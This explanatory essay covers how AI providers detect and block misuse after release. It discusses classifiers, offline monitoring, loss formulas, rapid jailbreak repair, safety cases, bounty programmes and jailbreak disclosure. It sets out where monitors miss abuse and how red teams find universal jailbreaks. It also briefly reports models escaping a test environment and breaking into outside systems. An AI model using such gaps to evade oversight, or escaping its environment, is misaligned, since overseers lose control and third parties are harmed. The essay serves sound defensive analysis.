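# How much harm AI misuse does before monitoring catches up

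## How AI misuse is caught after release, and how to count what gets through

AI misuse occurs when a person or group uses an AI model to harm others or break the law. For example, a scammer who has a chatbot write messages to victims is misusing it. Damage by a model that nobody asked for is a separate problem with different remedies.

Companies that offer models over the internet, such as Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), can usually check users' requests and the models' answers. This lets them use a strategy called detect-then-block, in which they allow use, watch for abuse, then ban the accounts responsible and update the filters. The alternative is restriction in advance, meaning any limit that applies before anyone has seen misuse. Examples are a filter set to refuse doubtful requests, an identity check, withholding a model altogether, and trusted access,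 in which the company gives sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic and OpenAI both mix the two strategies. Developers cannot use detect-then-block for an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, because they can neither monitor the copies nor recall them.

Detection takes time, and the harm continues in the meantime. The delay matters most for novel misuse, the kind a provider's detectors were not built or trained to recognise. Filters block much of the familiar abuse immediately, but novel misuse tends to continue until somebody notices it.

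### One scam, followed through the defences

Suppose a small group starts a rental scam with a chatbot. They ask it for listings of flats, friendly replies to applicants, and a polite message requesting a deposit. The flats do not exist, and ten people a day lose their money. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a real recruitment fraud in which the operators made similarly ordinary requests, pasting in clumsy English and asking Claude to make it sound native.

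The model is the first barrier. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), training teaches Claude to decline help with illegal activity and to recognise attempts to create malicious code or fraudulent content. Developers also train models to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 91.5% for the Astra model on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The rental scammers don't need a jailbreak, though, because a request to describe a sunny two-bedroom flat contains nothing to refuse.

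The next safeguard is the classifier, a smaller automated system that judges requests or answers and can block them in real time. Its false negative rate is the share of abuse it misses, and its false positive rate is the share of legitimate use it flags. For a given detector, lowering one usually raises the other. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage design that eases this trade-off. A probe that needs very little compute reads the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while answering) on all traffic, and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier that sees the question and answer together. The probe can over-flag because a flag leads to a second look instead of a refusal. In a month of live traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Testers made 198,000 attempts to break it and found one high-risk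 vulnerability.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement, described in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches on biological and chemical risks or on cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then decides whether to block the answer. On OpenAI's deliberately hard test set, the combined system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases.

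Those figures describe abuse that the classifiers were built to detect. The rental scam involves neither pathogens nor hacking, so OpenAI's first tier would have no reason to pass it to the second. Even where a provider runs a fraud classifier, the scam would look like a landlord answering applicants. Classifiers also miss conversations in familiar categories. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared the flags from Anthropic's classifiers on real conversations with a Claude model's ratings. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role play on sensitive themes. An unflagged conversation does not always contain a harmful answer, because the model may have refused. The classifiers also wrongly flagged job-seekers' CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons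 & Dragons creatures.

Offline monitoring, the analysis of stored usage after the answers have gone out, can still catch the scam once the listings are up and the first victim has paid. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explain why scoring one request at a time cannot do this. An instruction to click a button on a web page might come from a developer testing a site or from a click farm defrauding advertisers, and only the pattern over many requests distinguishes them.

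The method works in two passes. A language model first condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments), into a structured summary of a few hundred. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, and the model uses them to write a report on what the account as a whole is doing. The report assigns a tier of harm and cites interactions for a human to check. Human raters judged 96% of the first-pass summaries accurate enough to decide whether the use was harmful. To catch novel misuse, the prompt lists known harms but also asks for anything else that looks overtly harmful. In operation, the system flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors, which the list did not explicitly cover. A report on the rental scammers might describe one user advertising forty flats in nine cities, all with the same deposit message, and a reviewer would probably find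 that suspicious.

If the group spreads its work over fifty accounts, no single account looks as odd, and a tool that compares accounts, such as Clio, is more likely to catch the group. Clio extracts the topic of each conversation, turns it into a numerical vector and groups nearby vectors with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. A model then gives each group a title so that analysts can browse them. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts generating search-engine keywords on a single topic, although no individual conversation broke a rule. Clio depends on repetition, however, and its developers say it is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

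Offline monitoring also depends on stored data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company began keeping data for 30 days with its Fable 5 model because the most sophisticated misuse can stretch over many sessions and accounts. Many businesses in regulated industries found that hard to accept. In response, Anthropic developed a system that can keep the data in the customer's own cloud and send flags to the customer's staff, without review by Anthropic employees, so the speed of detection depends partly on the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing checks for customers whose data it does not keep assess each interaction separately, and previews an automated system to link them. A safeguard can also be missing from some of the traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran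 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026.

Sometimes the first sign of misuse comes from outside the AI company. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and open sources alongside the company's own detection tools. Anthropic also watches hacker forums and messaging platforms, and it invites security researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through the bug-reporting service HackerOne. In the rental scam, the earliest outside sign would probably be a victim's complaint to the police or to the housing site. The complaint would identify a fake listing but not the model that wrote it.

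Flags and tips are only suspicions, so somebody has to read the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues note that Anthropic takes no automatic action based on Clio's clusters alone, because a cluster might include innocent users as well as abusers. Once investigators confirm the scam, the provider bans the accounts. Providers can also take milder steps. Anthropic can steer the model's answers during a conversation by adding instructions to its prompt, and OpenAI applies stricter refusal rules to accounts it rates as higher risk.

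How quickly a ban comes depends partly on policy. OpenAI says that developers whose traffic repeatedly crosses its risk thresholds will first get an error and a warning email, then lose access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. An individual end user loses access completely when OpenAI has high confidence that they violated its rules. These rules currently cover suspicious biology and chemistry requests. Even in these fields, a warning period is understandable because the developer may have thousands of innocent users.

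The scammers can open new accounts, and anyone who hears of the trick can copy it. The last step is therefore to change the detectors so that they recognise the pattern no matter who uses it. This fix may not stop similar attacks. Before the release of GPT-5.6, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found universal cyber jailbreaks, which work across a whole class of harmful requests. It often found them within hours, though it had access to internal details that real attackers lack. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate each reported jailbreak, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

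### Where the clocks start and stop

With invented but plausible timings, the scam's history might run as follows.

| Day | Event | Effect on the clocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The first victim pays a deposit | Detection lag begins; exposure window opens |
| 6 | Offline monitoring flags an account | None |
| 9 | An investigator confirms the scam | Detection lag ends; response lag begins |
| 10 | The provider bans the accounts; the group returns with new ones | None |
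| 12 | An updated classifier blocks the pattern | Response lag ends; exposure window closes |

Detection lag is the time from the first harmful use to its confirmed recognition, here nine days. Response lag is the time from that recognition to a working block, here three days. Together they form a twelve-day exposure window, and the harm done in that window is the first-wave loss.

The ban on day 10 changes nothing in this example because the group came straight back. If it had given up, its own window would have closed that day, but the window for the method would have stayed open to imitators until day 12. So when a provider announces that it has banned the accounts behind an operation, readers can learn at most when that operator's window closed.

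The start date is harder to establish. Nobody knows on day 0 that the misuse has begun, so investigators reconstruct the date afterwards from stored logs. If a provider keeps 30 days of data and recognises a scam after 40 days, the logs from the first ten days will be gone, and the lag it measures will be too short.

### The loss formula

First-wave loss is the harm rate summed over the exposure window. If the harm rate is a constant r per day and the window lasts T days, the loss L is simply

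L = r × T

Ten victims a day for nine days make 90, and for twelve days 120.

Successful scams rarely stay the same size. The operators reinvest, and others copy them. If the harm rate starts at r and grows exponentially at a rate g, it has reached r × e^(gt) by day t, and adding it up from day 0 to day T gives

L = (r/g) × (e^(gT) − 1)

If the harm rate doubles every three days, g is ln 2 divided by 3, or about 0.231 per day. After nine days the rate has doubled three times, so e^(gT) is 8 and the loss is about 43.3 × 7, or 303 victims. After twelve days it has doubled a fourth time, and the loss is about 43.3 × 15, or 649 victims.

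| Exposure window | Victims, constant rate of 10 a day | Victims, starting at 10 a day and doubling every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 90 | 303 |
| 12 days | 120 | 649 |
| 16 days | 160 | 1,702 |

Adding a three-day response lag to a nine-day detection lag therefore raises the loss by a third in the constant case and more than doubles it in the growing case. The last row shows the effect a seven-day warning period would have if it applied to a scam like this. A real scam eventually stops doubling because it runs out of victims or staff, so the exponential column is a fair guide only for the first few doublings.

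The formula depends only on T, not on how T is divided between confirming the scam and blocking it. A day saved on either has the same effect, so a provider should shorten whichever is easier to shorten. Blocking is probably easier to plan for, because by then the provider knows what it is looking for.

The total harm is the first-wave loss plus the leak, which is the harm that continues after the block. If a share m of the misuse still gets through, the leak is m times the harm that would have followed without any block. OpenAI's system caught 80.6% on its hard cyber test, and using that figure for the block gives an m of 0.194. The test was deliberately difficult and covered a different kind of abuse, so the figure serves only to give the estimate a realistic size. At a constant ten victims a day, about two a day still lose money after the block, and after two months their losses equal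 those of the whole twelve-day first wave. If the misuse that gets through keeps doubling every three days, the harm rate returns to its pre-block level in about a week. Scammers who move to another provider or to an open-weight model also add to the leak, and the first provider will not see them do it.

All this requires knowing r, and usually nobody does. Clio and similar tools analyse conversations, not what users later do with the answers. In three of the four cases described in its 2025 account, Anthropic had not confirmed that the misuse succeeded in the real world.

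### Steady, burst and single-event misuse

How much a shorter lag helps depends on how the harm is spread over time. In steady misuse, harm accumulates gradually, as in the rental scam. In burst misuse, the harm is done within hours, as when an intruder uses AI agents to copy a company's customer database overnight. In single-event misuse, the harm comes from one act, such as the release of a pathogen by someone who got the missing laboratory step from a model.

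Let D be the time the misuse needs to do all its harm. At a constant rate, the first-wave loss is r times T or r times D, whichever is smaller. For steady misuse, D is very long, so the loss is r times T, and cutting the window T from twelve days to nine spares 30 of the 120 victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case of this type, in which an attacker used one stolen access key for roughly three weeks. Each day cut from that period would have reduced the harm.

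The same publication describes a burst in which another attacker took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. Cutting the delay from twelve days to nine would save none of them. To save half, the provider would have to confirm and block the theft within 17 hours of its start, assuming the attacker took the tokens at an even pace. Human investigation is rarely that fast, so most of the protection against bursts has to come from real-time classifiers, which are weakest against novel misuse. Fast follow-up is still somewhat useful because it can stop the next burst.

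For a single event, D is zero. The loss is the same whether the provider recognises the misuse an hour or a year later, and banning the account does not undo the help the person already received. Monitoring could prevent the loss only by catching the person before the harm begins, perhaps during weeks of preparation, and that could be worth more than anything else it does.

### Why fraud is the natural comparison

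The record of AI misuse is short and selective. Anthropic says its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found. Estimating how much harm misuse does before it is blocked therefore requires evidence from a field where defenders have been detecting and blocking abuse for longer, most obviously payment fraud.

When a bank blocks one trick, fraudsters try another, and honest customers change their habits too. This change over time in what abuse or normal use looks like is called concept drift, and it makes a fixed detector less accurate. An AI provider's new classifier would also become less accurate if rental scammers switched to holiday lets after their first ban.

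Payment fraud and AI misuse are also both rare, so even a good detector can flag more innocent cases than real ones. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is abusive, and a detector catches 95% of abuse with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Out of a million conversations, it flags 95 abusive ones and about 1,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in ten is real. Someone has to sort the real flags from the false ones, which lengthens the detection lag.

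Label delay, which the fraud literature calls verification latency, is the time it takes to learn whether a transaction or request was abusive. A cardholder may not notice a false charge until the monthly statement arrives, and until then the bank's records count the payment as good. AI providers are worse off because many requests are never labeled. The tenant who lost a deposit, for example, complains to a bank or a housing site without knowing that a chatbot was involved.

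Unlike AI misuse, fraud has decades of losses counted in money by institutions that often had to refund them and so had a reason to count. That record is most informative about steady misuse. It is somewhat informative about bursts, since thieves sometimes empty accounts overnight. It is much less useful for single events such as an epidemic, because that harm can't be refunded like a stolen payment.

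## The case for relying on fast detection and repair

The provider took twelve days to stop the rental scam, and by then 120 people had lost their deposits. Supporters of detect-then-block would acknowledge the loss but argue that no filter built beforehand stops every scheme, that this one was discovered only because someone ran it, and that providers can use a single confirmed case to improve their detectors and stop imitators. If they are right, a provider does more good by making every repair days faster than by holding a model back until its filters look perfect.

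### Iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. It releases increasingly capable models in steps, watches how people use them, and applies the lessons to the next release. In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared malicious uses. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), calls that worry misplaced in retrospect but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment, "one of the most important things we've figured out".

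OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from around March 2025, concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI now expects AI abilities to improve continuously, so that misuse of the current model is a good guide to misuse of the next. It also doubts that anyone can predict all the problems from theory. It previously expected dangerous abilities to arrive in one leap, in which case developers would learn little from today's models about tomorrow's and could only practise by treating each model with more caution than its abilities warranted.

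OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some support for relying on fast detection and repair. After a new model misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI turned the failures into tests, and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. A provider could turn cases of misuse into tests in the same way, though OpenAI's failures weren't misuse, since nobody had asked the model to misbehave.

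The weak point in this argument is its assumption of continuity, because harm can jump even when capability rises smoothly. If an attack has ten steps and a model can help with only nine, its users may do no damage. A slightly better model could then remove the last obstacle, and anyone monitoring the earlier model would have seen only failed attempts.

OpenAI makes exceptions for cases like this. The 2025 statement says that future risks may outweigh a model's benefits, and that the company might then limit the model to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed but not the AI itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, rules out deploying a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, still objected that the statement leans too far towards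 release, favouring it unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Evidence that strong will rarely exist for novel misuse, so it matters a great deal whether developers must show that a model is safe or critics must show that it is dangerous.

During 2026 OpenAI took on more of that burden. In April, Altman described iterative deployment as one strategy among several and widened it to include society's defences, such as countermeasures that work against any pathogen. He could also imagine periods when OpenAI would give its users less freedom in exchange for more resilience. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, said that the company's safeguards must stay ahead of its models' capabilities. By then, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, which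 hosts AI models, and the company had paused some training for two weeks. In September OpenAI required stronger safeguards before it would release Astra, its first model rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

Much of this concerns what models do unprompted, so it doesn't mean OpenAI has given up on detecting and then blocking misuse. On government policy, OpenAI still prefers to learn as it goes, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening them with experience. But OpenAI wants a written safety argument before it continues training, so it no longer relies on deployment alone to reveal the dangers.

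### Closing a whole class from one example

The technical evidence for fast repair starts with *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). People had publicly broken leading defences against jailbreaks within hours of their release, and a decade of similar research on image recognition had made little progress. So the researchers asked how well a defender could do by responding quickly to each break instead of trying to build an unbreakable filter.

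Their test used three language models, each behind a filter that screened users' requests. The researchers attacked them with six published jailbreak strategies, then gave the defence a few successful attacks for each strategy, or only one in the hardest version of the test. A language model summarised how each example worked and wrote imitations that made other harmful requests, 1,000 for each strategy. The researchers call this step jailbreak proliferation. They then updated the defence using a mix of these imitations and harmless requests.

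They then measured how often fresh attacks of the same type succeeded, how often a modified version new to the defence succeeded, and how often the updated system refused harmless requests from real ChatGPT users.

Of the five updating methods compared, retraining the filter worked best. After one example per strategy, it cut the success rate of familiar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified attacks by more than 15. A method that needs less computation, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules, also did well on familiar attacks, but its effectiveness fell much more on modified ones. When the filter was retrained on the examples alone, without imitations, 12% of attacks succeeded across both test sets, compared with about 1.3% with the full thousand imitations.

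Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. This result makes the retraining look somewhat better than it is, because the retrained filter had trained on conversations like those in the test and the original probably never had.

The benchmark measured only repair, not detection. It supplied the defender with each successful attack, on the assumption that a provider can recognise a jailbreak after the answer has gone out. Peng and colleagues say that in practice their approach needs timely identification, a timely response, and failures that each do limited harm. They also ask how often people try out a jailbreak on something trivial, such as making the model swear, before using it for something dangerous. If that's common, a provider gets an early warning while little harm has been done.

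The method looks unpromising for misuse in which each message resembles a legitimate one. A filter can learn what is odd about a jailbreak prompt, but one trained on a thousand imitations of the rental scammers' messages would block honest landlords too. The repair would have to use the pattern across an account's messages, which Peng and colleagues did not test.

### What developers have shown since

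Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a more realistic trial. The report covers protections for models that might help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts that human testers had written to attack its classifiers and split them by date. It generated imitations of the earlier half, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

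Here the later attacks came from people rather than from a researcher's list of modifications. But those people were attacking an older system, so none of them had searched the retrained classifier for gaps, as a real attacker would.

In the report, building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, but putting it into production could add days. Anthropic's plan allows one to ten days for ordinary adjustments, and weeks to months for an attack that exposes a fundamental weakness. Computing time therefore accounts for very little of the lag, and most of it is probably checking and deployment, which a company can shorten by preparing in advance. OpenAI has done something like this for its own research runs. It expects staff to pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much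 computing power as the activity it monitors. However, pausing one experiment is much easier than changing a filter that millions of customers depend on.

Quick repairs also make classifiers block more harmless requests. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, the retrained classifier's false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that adding more harmless biology to the training data would probably fix this. If it doesn't, the false positive rate will rise with every repair, and a provider that patches weekly could end up with the over-cautious filter that iterative deployment was meant to avoid.

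Anthropic predicted that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on 10 to 20% of days, or fewer. That share depends on how often new ones appear and how long each lasts. If each lasts five days, the prediction implies a new one every 25 to 50 days. If one appeared every ten days instead, the model would be exposed half the time. Anthropic found the predicted level acceptable because it believes a would-be weapon-maker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, so access that keeps disappearing is of limited use. It concedes some uncertainty, since a person might get a good plan in one short session and carry it out without further help.

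By 2026 the better-defended models could withstand many known attacks. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes a test in which FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, ran about 1,500 attacks, drawn largely from public material, against four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but the test found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at under $300 each in usage fees. Developers can evidently block many publicly known attacks, though some have not done so.

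FAR.AI's test left out attackers who adjust their approach after each refusal, and FAR.AI calls it a minimum standard. The UK AI Security Institute's testers, who did adjust, found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before its release. Xander Davies of the institute says in *State of Jailbreaks* that attacks grow more sophisticated as defences improve. Fast repair therefore has to keep working against harder attacks, and the 2024 and 2025 experiments can't show that it will.

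### How fast is fast enough?

A developer can't judge whether a model is safe to release just from a 20-fold drop in attack success. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this as the main gap in safeguard testing, since developers need to know what to measure and what score is good enough. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose filling the gap with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. Their example is for a hypothetical developer worried about novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

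The developer first measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of requests that such a novice would need answered. A red team, paid to attack the safeguards, then tries to get the answers, and the developer records how many each member obtains for the time spent. Frequent bans would keep interrupting the red team's work, so the developer adds a time penalty instead of banning a member. A separate team sets the penalty by testing how long a banned user needs to regain access.

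The next step turns effort into expected harm. Let a be the number of attempts a year and D the damage from a successful one. Let p(t) be the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds, and f(t) the distribution of how long people keep trying. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success, weighted by how long people persist. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference, called the uplift, is the harm the assistant adds.

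Safeguards lower p(t) by wasting the attacker's time. Suppose a novice needs r answers and would make Q requests a day with an unguarded model, so that the work takes r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for all r requests takes a further E(r) days, then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The novice gets equally far, only later, and many will have given up by then.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 novices a year each spend three months on an attempt, and each success does $10 million of damage. Without AI, a month's work adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success. With an unguarded assistant that answers 60 requests a month, it adds 1 point. The red team finds that getting each answer past the safeguards takes an extra day and a half, so 60 answers take 90 extra days. Progress that took one month now takes four, and a month's work adds only 0.25 points.

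| | No assistant | Unguarded assistant | Safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after three months | 0.3% | 3% | 0.75% |
| Expected harm per year | $3 million | $30 million | $7.5 million |
| Uplift per year | n/a | $27 million | $4.5 million |

If the developer has set a limit of $15 million a year, it can release the safeguarded assistant but not the unguarded one.

The estimate changes after release because many more people start looking for holes in the safeguards. In the safety case, the red team therefore keeps working for as long as the model is available. Its members may search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as a novice might, and the developer can also pay outsiders for reports. Whenever someone finds a quicker way through, E(r) shrinks and the estimated harm rises. The scheme's most attractive feature is probably that this estimate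 can rise before anyone has been hurt, whereas victims' complaints arrive after the damage. The developer promises to act before the estimate crosses the limit, by repairing the safeguards or, if that fails, by restricting access.

How long it has depends on how quickly attackers can exploit a break. Suppose a universal jailbreak appears and cuts the evasion time to zero. In the example, expected harm doesn't leap to the unguarded level overnight, since people finishing their attempts the next day have had only one day of easy answers. Someone who finishes s months after the break has had s fast months and 3 − s slow ones. The yearly uplift, in millions of dollars, is then

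U = 4.5 + 7.5 × s

for the first three months. It reaches the limit of 15 after 1.4 months, or 42 days. Clymer and colleagues ran a simulation of the same kind with different example values and got three months. They allow their developer one month to respond, a figure they call arbitrary, so in both cases the repair comes in time.

But that month begins only when the developer identifies the problem. If the jailbreak in the example circulates for two weeks first, a 30-day repair finishes on day 44, two days too late. The pace of the attack matters even more. If an attempt takes one week instead of three months, with the same chances of success, the uplift passes the limit in a little over three days. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a developer probably couldn't update its safeguards in time against fast attacks, and leave that problem open. Their case is also hard to make when a few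 answers are enough to cause serious harm.

The jailbreak can still do harm while staying under the limit. At any moment, 25 of the example's novices are partway through an attempt. A month of free access raises each one's chance of success by 0.75 percentage points, which adds about $1.9 million of expected damage in total. A repair in five days would cut that to about $0.3 million.

Clymer and colleagues describe theirs as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Among other things, it assumes that a jailbreak doesn't change the number of misuse attempts, which seems optimistic for a jailbreak that has spread across the internet. Still, anyone who thinks a month is too long can point to the number they think is wrong, which is hard to do with a general promise to respond quickly.

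### Whether the developer hears about the flaw

Reporting channels exist to prevent delays like those two lost weeks. Anthropic's 2025 bounty programme paid $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks relevant to the weapons it was guarding against. In an earlier public challenge, 339 people got past Anthropic's classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four answered all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. At that pace, the top reward would come to about $520 an hour.

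The programme is meant to make criminals compete with many bounty hunters to find jailbreaks. To keep using a private jailbreak, a criminal has to find it well before any bounty hunter does, or buy it and hope that no other buyer reports it for the reward. Anthropic considers success unlikely in both cases, and the argument is good as long as there are many bounty hunters and the reward exceeds the black-market price. Anthropic says it will watch for signs that the reward is too low.

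Once reports arrive, somebody has to decide which to fix first. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale, developed with industry partners, for rating jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. The rating adds up scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
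- How many different hacking tasks does it work on?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker get hold of it?

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Reviewers may raise the total, for instance when no repair is in sight, but they may not lower it. This limits the temptation to play down an embarrassing report, although the company's own reviewers could still choose low scores from the start.

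The last two questions are about how much time the developer has. The developer needs to detect a jailbreak almost immediately if it is already public and easy to use, but can take the time to repair it carefully if a trusted researcher has kept it confidential.

But people who find jailbreaks often have nowhere to report them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Their bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks require researchers to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement, and accept a grade based on criteria they can't see. The agreements also leave it unclear whether researchers may warn another company whose model has the same flaw. Anthropic opened a much less restrictive channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5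 after the US government had the model suspended. Anyone can use it without signing an agreement and may also tell other affected companies, but Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) do worse, excluding jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI directs such reports to an email address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted screenshots of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google offers a thumbs-down button and a legal complaint form, neither of which lets a researcher explain how a jailbreak works. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term effort across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, citing evidence that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

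One unanswered email doesn't establish how often companies ignore reports, and SpaceXAI may have fixed the flaw without writing back. Gleave also has a stake, since he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. But the evidence of gaps in the companies' published rules doesn't depend on that email. The gaps also fit FAR.AI's results. Of the four models tested, only the two from companies with reporting routes held out. With so few models, that could easily be a coincidence, or both the reporting routes and the stronger models could reflect a company's general investment in safety.

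Legal risk may explain some of the silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a known danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by a common standard, alert every affected company at once, and publish how long each takes to fix the problem. Software security has had a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into that centre's process, though companies can choose whether to engage with it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes how four outside organisations will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside, with set periods for responsible disclosure.

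A public record of repair times would be especially useful, because the case for fast repair depends on them and outsiders can't currently check them. Even a perfect clearinghouse would cover only the flaws that people look for. Researchers look for jailbreaks, but the rental scammers didn't need one. Anthropic lists fraud and scams as outside the scope of its cyber classifiers, so its severity scale would probably not apply to them. The provider has to find that kind of misuse itself.

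## Two cases against relying on detection: restrict access, or protect the targets

If a provider has to find scams like the rental fraud by itself, it will find some of them late and others never. Some critics conclude that access to a model should be restricted before anyone misuses it, at least where the harm can't be repaired. Others doubt that anyone can control access for long, because criminals can switch to open-weight models or to less careful companies. These critics would rather focus on protecting the people and systems that criminals attack.

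### When making wrongdoers pay is not enough

The case for controlling access draws on an old question in law and economics about when the state should set rules beforehand and when it should let people take risks and make them pay for any harm. Making people pay often works well. A factory owner who must pay for smoke damage has a reason to fit a filter, and no official needs to know which filter suits the factory best.

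In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell identified four considerations for choosing between liability and rules set in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the people creating the risk could pay for the harm, how likely they are to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to administer. Liability has the advantage if private parties know more than the authorities, but their having little money or a good chance of escaping a lawsuit favours rules.

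Shavell was writing about accidents, and people who misuse AI usually intend the harm, but the arithmetic of deterrence is similar. Let h be the harm a person does, y the value of what he owns, and q the chance that somebody sues him. On average he can expect to pay

q × min(h, y)

because nobody can collect more than he has. Suppose each of the 120 tenants in the rental scam lost $1,000, the scammers have $20,000 left, and there is a 5% chance that anyone sues them. They took $120,000 and can expect to pay $1,000.

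Shavell's *Liability for accidents* (2008) explains that the usual correction for wrongdoers who often escape is to multiply the damages by 1/q, where q is the chance of being held liable. The scammers would then owe 20 times the harm, or $2.4 million. But they have only $20,000, so their expected payment is still $1,000. Higher damages would deter a rich polluter who is hard to trace, but they don't further deter people who already can't pay for the harm they cause.

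An anonymous misuser is hard to sue because the victims don't know who he is, and the provider may have only an email address and a stolen card number. Identity checks would raise q, but they also restrict access in advance. Even if the victims learned his name, each of them might have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

Identifying a misuser makes less difference if they can't pay damages. A student who starts an epidemic could not compensate even one bereaved family. Prison might deter some people who own nothing, and Shavell lists criminal liability among the remedies for this problem, but no one can imprison a misuser who has disappeared or lives in a country whose courts won't act.

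Shavell's other remedies include vicarious liability, which makes someone with some control over the wrongdoer pay for the harm. In AI misuse, that would naturally be the provider. A provider that had to compensate the tenants would have a reason to shorten its exposure window or restrict access, whichever was cheaper, and it knows its own systems better than a regulator does. This argument is good for moderate harms but fails for the largest ones, because even a big company can do more damage than it could pay for. Liability would also be hard to apply to open-weight models, since victims would struggle to prove which model the attacker had used.

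Rules in advance have a different weakness. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, considers a regulator who can't distinguish risky parties from safe ones and so has to set a single standard for all of them. Suppose companies that build apps on an AI model can each spend x thousand dollars a year vetting their customers, and the chance of a serious incident is 1/(1 + x). An incident would do $1,000 of harm at half of the companies and $49,000 at the other half. With h also in thousands of dollars, the total cost is

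x + h/(1 + x)

which is lowest when x = √h − 1. The low-risk companies should therefore spend nothing and the high-risk ones $6,000. A regulator who knows only that the average harm is $25,000 would make everyone spend $4,000.

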